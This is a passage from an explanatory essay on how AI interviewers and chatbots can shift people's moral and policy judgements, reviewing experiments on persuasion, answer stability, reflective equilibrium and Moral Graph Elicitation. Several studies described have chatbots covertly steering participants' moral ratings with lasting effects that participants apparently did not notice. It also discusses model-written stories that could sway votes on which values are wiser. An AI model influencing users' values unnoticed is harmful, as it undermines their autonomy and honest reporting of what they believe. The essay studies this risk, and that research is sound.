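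For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to change the participant's rating, arguing for leniency if it was above 5 and for a stricter view if it was below 5. After the other four, participants chatted about unrelated topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated all eight acts again after about two weeks.

| Average rating of immorality | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
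|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The shift towards strictness had an effect size of 1.58 and the shift towards leniency 0.83, and both lasted at least two weeks. Teng and colleagues write that the effects had grown stronger by then, but the differences between the second and third ratings weren't statistically significant. Participants found the two kinds of chatbot equally likeable and convincing. The researchers infer that people didn't notice the influence, though they don't report asking participants whether they did.

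The design leaves open another explanation, regression to the mean. Some very high or low first ratings are partly accidental, and people who gave them tend to give more moderate ones when they rate again. This would produce the same pattern, because the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up. The unrelated chats don't fully rule this out, because they followed both high and low ratings, so movements towards the middle would cancel out in the average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded regression to the mean. Choosing the chatbot's direction at random for every act would be a more transparent test.

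The more important limitation for value interviews is that the neutral chats were about unrelated topics. Five minutes of friendly talk about pets didn't change people's average view of a manager who promotes a relative, but the chats didn't test what happens when a model asks neutral questions about the manager.

### A neutral conversation about the issue itself

Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, did include a neutral conversation on the topic people were judging. They randomly assigned participants to discuss US defence spending with one of three chatbots, and 336 completed the study. Participants rated their support for spending before and after the conversation, from 1 (decrease substantially) to 8 (increase substantially).

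Support rose by 0.18 points on average after conversations with the chatbot that favoured more spending, and fell by 0.44 with the one that favoured less. It also fell by 0.25 with the neutral chatbot, which was instructed to ask balanced questions and avoid persuading anyone. That fall wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The study had no group without a conversation, so it's unclear whether the balanced questions made people reconsider or ratings would have fallen anyway.

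The effect of the chatbot that favoured more spending differed significantly from that of the neutral chatbot, by 0.43 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations. The effect of the chatbot that favoured less spending did not differ significantly from the neutral one. More than half of the shift among people who used it also occurred in the neutral group, so before-and-after changes alone would have overstated its effect.

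Wise and colleagues also report that arguments against a person's values can backfire. Of the 35 conservatives who talked with the chatbot that favoured less spending, 12 moved towards more. But so did nine of the 35 who talked with the neutral chatbot, and a difference of three people could easily be chance. The evidence among liberals is weaker still, since about 11% of those who heard the case for more spending moved towards less, compared with 13% in the neutral group.

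The paper presents the study as a test of framing, but the researchers told two of the chatbots both to appeal to fiscal conservatism and to persuade people, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from the framing.

### Why some studies find a shift and others don't

The five experiments on moral, policy and value judgements compared different things.

| Study | Comparison | What people judged afterwards | Effect right afterwards | Effect later |
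|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Writing a paragraph | New cases | No visible shift | Not measured |
| Rahman and colleagues | Reading a fixed AI text | General value priorities | 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations | No significant difference by the next task |
| Wise and colleagues | Neutral chat on the same topic | The policy they had discussed | About 0.4 standard deviations for one chatbot, not significant for the other | Not measured |
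| Lyu and colleagues (first experiment) | A model with the opposing theory | The dilemmas they had discussed | 0.90 to 0.98 standard deviations | 0.53 to 0.73 after two weeks |
| Teng and colleagues | Unrelated chat | The act they had discussed | Up 1.25 or down 0.5 points on a nine-point scale | Still present after two weeks |

The bread study found no effect, but it could have missed one as large as Rahman and colleagues found, so the two results are compatible. If an interview made people 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations more lenient, about 64% to 70% of them would excuse a case that half would otherwise excuse. With 91 people in one group and 30 in the other, a standard test on that case would detect the increase a quarter to a half of the time. A shift in the same direction on every case would have been easier to detect.

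It's also possible that the bread interviews really had less effect. GPT-4 asked questions but didn't offer considerations when asked, and many people already have a view about a starving person who steals bread. We can't tell from the data whether the effect was smaller or the study failed to detect it.

The effects may have differed in duration because the studies asked people to judge different things at follow-up. Teng and colleagues' participants rated the act they had discussed, and Lyu and colleagues' participants judged the same dilemmas again. Two weeks later, they could have remembered an argument or their own last answer and repeated it. Rahman and colleagues gave people a new dilemma and new questionnaire items, so there was no earlier answer to repeat. A conversation may therefore have a lasting effect on a particular verdict but only a brief one on a person's general priorities.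 Lyu and colleagues' policy ratings are the best evidence of a wider effect, but the team collected them only in the same session as the conversation.

Advocacy probably matters as well. The two experiments with lasting effects used models that argued for a position or applied one theory throughout, while Rahman and colleagues instructed their models to do neither. But the studies also differed in their participants, models, topics and measures, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to advocacy.

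None of these experiments randomly varied the framing used by an interviewer that was only trying to learn what people think, so the earlier example with two openings about honesty is still an untested prediction. If one opening moved people's value scores 0.37 standard deviations further than the other, a study with about 115 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But the 0.37 figure comes from comparing a conversation with a fixed text. The difference may be smaller between two conversations that vary only in their opening, and researchers would then need more people to detect it.

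## Whether a changed answer is a clearer value or a distorted one

An experiment can show that an interview changed someone's answer without showing whether the new answer is better. Suppose two patients need the same kidney. One has waited seven years but used to drink heavily, while the other has waited three years and never drank. A respondent chooses the patient who never drank, because the other man damaged his own health. When the interviewer asks whether it would matter if he had started drinking at 14, in a home where both parents drank, she changes her mind.

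We can't tell from the transcript whether the question reminded her of her long-held belief that people deserve less blame for what they could hardly control, or simply made her feel sorry for a neglected child. If she simply felt sorry for the child, a description of the other patient's children might have changed her answer back.

### Values reported, constructed or put into words

One view is that the respondent already held an opinion before the interview, and each answer reported it accurately or inaccurately. Li and colleagues assume this in their formula, which compares predictions with a fixed set of the respondent's own judgements. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) likewise write of "true moral preferences" that a survey may fail to ascertain, though they allow that these may change. If this view is right, an interview measures an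 existing opinion, so the interviewer should use neutral wording, repeat important questions and treat unexplained differences between answers as errors. The interviewer can still mention the patient's childhood, but only to help the respondent notice what she already thinks.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found reason to doubt that people always have an existing preference to measure. In experiments published in 1971, they offered people one bet with a good chance of a small prize and another with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. Gamblers in a Las Vegas casino later did the same with their own money. People seem to focus on the chance of winning when they choose a bet and on the size of the prize when they price one. Both answers are sincere, so it is hard to say which bet these people really preferred.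 Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it.

If the respondent had no settled view about the drinker, the interviewer has no original answer to protect. Leaving out his childhood frames the case just as mentioning it does. In 1993, Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote with Robin Gregory that designers of surveys about what nature is worth should work as architects, who help build values, and not as archaeologists, who uncover them. In an interview, this means making sure the respondent has considered the main facts on both sides before she answers, and recording which facts the interviewer supplied. A designer who thinks all answers are constructed could abuse this view to excuse almost any influence.

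The philosopher Charles Taylor took a position between these two in "What Is Human Agency?" (1977). He argued that what matters to us is often vague until we find words for it, and that the words then affect how we experience it. One of his examples is a man struggling with his weight who sees overeating as degrading. If somebody persuades him that it is only a question of which choice brings more satisfaction, his struggle changes. But Taylor also thought that a person can describe what matters to him wrongly, and that because the description shapes him, the mistake can distort the value as well as misstate it.

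On Taylor's view, an interviewer should offer its wording tentatively and let the respondent compare it with her experience. For example, it could ask whether "he wasn't to blame" or "I felt sorry for him" comes closer to what changed her mind. His view also makes it more serious for a model to attribute words to someone that she didn't use. If the participant in the abortion interview came to think of her faith in terms of "loyalty", the card would have changed what it was meant to record.

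### Reflective equilibrium

A counterexample can lead people to adjust their principles and verdicts to fit each other, and people can also do this on purpose as a method for changing their minds. Nelson Goodman described the method in 1955 for the rules of logic. We give up a rule if it leads to a conclusion we refuse to accept, and a conclusion if it breaks a rule we refuse to change. John Rawls applied the method to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called its end point reflective equilibrium.

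Suppose the respondent starts with the principle that the kidney should go to whoever has waited longest. The interviewer describes a patient who has waited seven years and would gain one year of life, and another who has waited five years and would gain 20. She chooses the second patient, so she revises her principle to let a large difference in years gained outweigh a small difference in waiting time.

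Next, the interviewer describes a former drinker who has waited longer than his rival for a kidney and would live longer with it. The interviewee wants to refuse him, but under her principle he should get the kidney. In the first case she changed her principle, but this time she keeps it and withdraws her verdict, because she decides that heavy drinking is largely an illness. Her principle and verdicts now agree, though a new case could bring them into conflict again.

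A standard objection is that a different order of cases could have led her to different views. If she had considered the drinker first, she might have decided that people who damaged their own health should wait behind those who didn't. She might then have applied that principle to a patient with severe obesity and accepted the result. Her views would have been just as consistent. This is a practical worry for interviewers, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of cases influenced which principles even professional philosophers endorsed.

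One reply is that she should start only from judgements she has reason to trust. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes these "considered" judgements as the ones left after a person sets aside any that come from haste, self-interest, coercion or errors in thinking. This removes some bad starting points, but a person can hold a prejudice calmly and with nothing to gain from it. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that making prejudices consistent only rearranges them.

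Rawls and, later, Norman Daniels gave a stronger reply, that she should consider more than her own principles and verdicts. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, she also compares rival principles, the arguments for them and relevant background theories. Those theories need support from evidence that doesn't depend on her moral views. For example, research on how much control people have over addiction could undermine a principle that blames drinkers for their illness. Considering all this narrows the possible end points but may not leave just one, and Rawls left open whether everyone would reach the same equilibrium.

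Another option is to accept that there can be several sets of principles and verdicts. This is easier for an interviewer than for a philosopher looking for the correct principle, because different people can be expected to hold different views. It becomes a problem when one person's result depends on the order of her cases. The interviewer could then show her both sets side by side and ask which she would stand by. If she can't choose, her view is unsettled, and the interviewer should record that instead of either set.

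### The same choice on ten days

People also change their answers when nobody is trying to influence them. Boerstler and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of kidney patients in ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which appeared in every session. They designed three of the six so that nearly everyone would agree, and three so that people would disagree. They shuffled the order of the patients and their features to make the repeats harder to recognise. The analysis included 19 people in one version of the study and 52 in the other.

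In one controversial pair from the larger study, the first patient would gain 10 years of life from a transplant, had waited five years, had one elderly dependant, could work 20 hours a week afterwards and was underweight. The second patient would gain 20 years, had waited three, had no dependants, could work 40 hours a week and was obese. People chose the first patient 52.9% of the time.

The researchers measured stability as the share of a person's answers that matched her more frequent choice. In the larger study, stability was at least 99% for the uncontroversial pairs and 86% to 88% for the controversial ones. Only five of the 52 people in that study were perfectly consistent on all six pairs. In the smaller study, only one pair turned out to be controversial, and its stability was 90%.

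These figures make people sound steadier than they were. The lowest possible score is 50%, and someone who tossed a coin 20 times would score about 59% on average. It is also useful to know how often two answers from the same person differ. If she makes her usual choice with probability $s$, two independent answers differ with probability $2s(1-s)$. With an average stability $\bar{s}$ of 0.86 and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.14 across people, roughly what the study found, the average is:

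$$2(\bar{s} - \bar{s}^2 - \sigma^2) \approx 2(0.86 - 0.74 - 0.02) = 0.20$$

So if an interviewer asked about a controversial pair on two different days, about one person in five would give different answers, even without any persuasion in between. Researchers running a before-and-after study with no control group could easily mistake these changes for an effect of the interview.

Carelessness doesn't explain the changes well. People took an average of 1.4 to 4.6 seconds longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. When the larger study asked them to confirm each choice, they went back less than 2% of the time. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much either. In one uncontroversial pair, the patients differed on all five features, as in the controversial pairs, yet 99% of answers matched the person's usual choice.

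The best-supported explanation for changed answers is that some choices were close. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, then added up the weights to get a priority score for each patient. On controversial pairs of patients, people were less consistent when the two scores were closer together (a correlation of 0.43 between the gap and stability). Part of this correlation may come from the method, because the researchers estimated the weights from all of a person's answers. If someone wavers over a pair, the estimated scores for its two patients will tend to be similar.

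A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), avoided this problem by estimating the weights from other pairs. It analysed 404 people who had completed three to five sessions, and again found that people were less consistent on choices that were close for them. Depending on the pair, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time.

Some people also seemed to change how they decided, and those in the more consistent half of the group tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them, which would make the later answers better evidence of their values. Or they may have been tired and started ignoring things they cared about, which would make the earlier answers better evidence. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone, even over several sessions, can't separate these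 explanations, because the choices don't include people's reasons.

### What to record when the answers differ

An interviewer that can ask for reasons can better judge why an answer changed, but only if it keeps the old answer. If it replaces the old answer with the new one, nobody can later tell whether the respondent learned something, made a mistake or never had a firm view. The record should include both answers with their dates, the exact wording and order of the cases, and anything the interviewer said in between. The interviewer can then point out the difference and ask about it.

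| What the respondent says | What to record | How an assistant could use it |
|---|---|---|
| "I misread the case on Monday." | The corrected verdict, with the slip marked | Rely on the corrected verdict |
| "I didn't know he could do well with a new kidney." | Both verdicts and the new belief | Use the later verdict unless the belief turns out to be false |
| "They seem about equal to me." | A close call | Predict a probability near 50%, and ask her if it matters |
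| "I no longer think blame should count." | Both verdicts, her reason and what prompted it | Treat the new view as provisional and ask again later |
| "I don't know why I said that." | An unexplained change | Ask again on another day |

Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who is indifferent between two patients can choose differently each time while following the same principles. A changed answer in a close call therefore needn't mean that the respondent or the interview is at fault. But the choice matters to the patients, so a system that allocates kidneys shouldn't present the respondent's latest answer as a firm preference.

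Repeating a question helps more with some people than with others. If a respondent makes her usual choice 86% of the time, the majority of three independent answers will match it about 95% of the time. If she makes it only 60% of the time, the majority will match it just 65% of the time, and "undecided" describes her better than either answer. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating difficult questions when the stakes are high, and think one session may be enough when people have clear preferences.

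### Asking other people whether a change is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues had other people judge which changes are improvements. Their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, begins with the interviews that produce values cards. GPT-4 then writes a story about a fictional person who used to choose by one participant's value and now chooses by another's. Other participants read the story and say whether this person has become wiser.

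Here, one value is "wiser" than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. This could be because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one or balances the old one against other concerns. A mere change of interest doesn't count. A parent who stops trying to spark a child's curiosity and concentrates on a healthy family life has turned to something else that matters, and the participants didn't rank either value above the other.

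They did rank igniting curiosity above instilling discipline when a child lacks motivation. To write that story, GPT-4 first named something both values were supposedly about, a sense of achievement and personal growth. It then explained what the change had made clear, and rewrote the items on the discipline card to fit curiosity. In the story, the narrator forces himself through routines until he is exhausted. After a chat with a friend about astronomy, he spends hours happily doing research and realises curiosity can bring achievement without force.

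Each participant judged three stories. When enough participants agreed that one value was wiser than another, the researchers drew an arrow, or edge, from the less wise value to the wiser one. The resulting network is the moral graph. PageRank, an algorithm Google developed to rank web pages, then identifies the top values. It counts indirect support, so if people judge B wiser than A and C wiser than B, the judgement about A and B also raises C's score.

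The trial with 500 Americans produced a graph of 85 values and 100 edges, with only one small cycle (a loop in which each value is supposedly wiser than the last). According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the team's earlier report on the trial, 71 edges had enough votes, and people disagreed too much about which value was wiser on only two of them. It also reports that 71% of participants felt the process had clarified their thinking.

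At the end, the researchers showed participants their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. In 89% of cases, participants agreed that their value's position was fair. An appendix treats this figure as the share who endorsed the wiser value ahead of their own, which is a stronger claim, because people can accept the position as fair and still prefer their own value.

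### When the model writes the story

An obvious objection is that GPT-4 wrote the evidence that participants judged. In the curiosity story, discipline is exhausting and curiosity is delightful, so the narrator's conclusion is hard to resist. The opposite story would be just as easy to write. In it, a man follows every new interest, finishes nothing, and envies a friend who practises the piano for an hour each day. He takes up a routine, finally gets good at something, and realises that his curiosity had needed discipline.

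The high level of agreement doesn't refute this objection. If GPT-4 consistently favoured curiosity over discipline, its stories would too, and readers who found them convincing would produce a graph with few cycles. Chen and colleagues found that later models do lean towards growth and exploration, though this doesn't prove that GPT-4's stories did. Participants were free to answer "no" or "not sure", but if a story was one-sided, their votes are still weak evidence about the values in it.

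Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people. A direct test, which the paper doesn't report, would show a random half of the participants the story from discipline to curiosity and the other half the reverse. If 80% called the first change wiser and only 20% called the second one wiser, their judgements would reflect something about the values. If the second figure were 75% instead, the judgements would mostly reflect GPT-4's ability to write a good story. A commenter on the team's forum post, *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, asked whether the team had data on how changes to the process affect the results.

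The team's plans for the method make the test more important. They hope a much more capable AI could one day propose new values for people to check. The Meaning Alignment Institute says this would require moral reasoning that is "hard to counterfeit". An AI shouldn't be able to make just any change of values sound wise. If GPT-4 could already make both a change and its reverse sound wise, the method would fail that condition. The researchers suggest replacing invented stories with changes that real participants describe in interviews. This would stop the model from making up the events, although it could still choose which ones to show.

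Even if the stories were fair, the votes couldn't show that one person's changed answer, such as the kidney respondent's, is a clearer version of what that person believed. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) says that the graph can identify the "wisest values of a collective", which may help a company that needs one set of rules for everyone.

In the abortion interview, for example, the participant's card belonged to a part of the graph where the winning value was "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues count this value as progress because it is less ideological. But the participant had said that the Bible gives guidance for almost any circumstance, and she never mentioned conscience. Even if other people are right that the new value is wiser, she may still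 think it loses what she cared about most.

### Four possible tests of a changed answer

For an individual, the evidence has to come from that person. If the kidney respondent now says the former drinker should get the kidney, a natural test is whether she still thinks so two weeks later. This would catch a passing mood or a temporary change like the ones Rahman and colleagues found. But manipulated answers can last that long too, as they did in the experiment by Teng and colleagues.

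Teng and colleagues also asked how severely the wrongdoers should be punished, and these ratings changed much less consistently than the immorality ratings. If people had come to see the acts more clearly, related judgements might have changed as well. But the researchers note that punishment is a separate kind of judgement and that they had instructed the chatbot to change only the immorality ratings, so this is only a hint that people had not come to see the acts more clearly. A changed answer may also fail to last because the respondent had a real insight but slipped back into an old habit of thought.

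The interviewer could instead tell her how it influenced her and ask whether she stands by the new answer. It might say that it mentioned the man's childhood but nothing equally moving about the other patient. An experiment on a different kind of judgement suggests disclosure can work. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate how sympathetic they found 20 faces, then showed them some ratings that were three points away from their own. People missed the change about 41% of the time. After the researchers told them that some ratings had been altered and asked for the originals, people gave the altered rating in only 3% of trials.

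But remembering a number is easier than working out what one would have thought without hearing an argument. Warnings also didn't protect people from the influence of Williams-Ceci and colleagues' biased writing assistant. The respondent could likewise know how the interviewer influenced her and still endorse her answer because of that influence. She could also reject a good point because she is annoyed that someone tried to steer her.

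A tougher test would use two interviewers with opposite aims, one looking for reasons to give the drinker the kidney and the other for reasons to refuse him. If she gives both the same verdict, neither interviewer's slant can easily explain it. But both interviewers could miss the same mistake. If she wrongly believes that a transplanted kidney almost always fails in a former drinker, and neither interviewer asks about this, she will refuse him both times, even though learning the truth could change her mind. Her answers may also differ for a good reason, because the choice is close for her.

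Finally, the interviewer could ask her to explain the new view in her own words, without showing her the transcript. This would catch a respondent who had only agreed to be polite, but not one who is good at finding reasons. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey of moral opinions and used a magic trick to reverse some of their answers. When they went back over the survey, 69% of people failed to notice at least one of two reversals, and people often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments before. If people can explain a view they never chose, a fluent explanation can't show that an interview clarified anything. A poor explanation doesn't show that a value isn't hers either, since people can be sure of a verdict they struggle to justify.

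An answer that passes all four tests deserves more trust than one that passes a single test, because one test may catch a mistake that another misses. An answer based on the mistaken belief about transplants could still pass all four, so the interviewer also needs to examine what changed her mind. Someone can check a factual claim, and the interviewer can test a moral consideration by applying it to a person she finds less sympathetic, such as a patient who had an equally hard childhood but turned to violent crime instead of drink. If her reason is that the patient had little control, she should be willing to excuse this one too, or to say what makes his case different.
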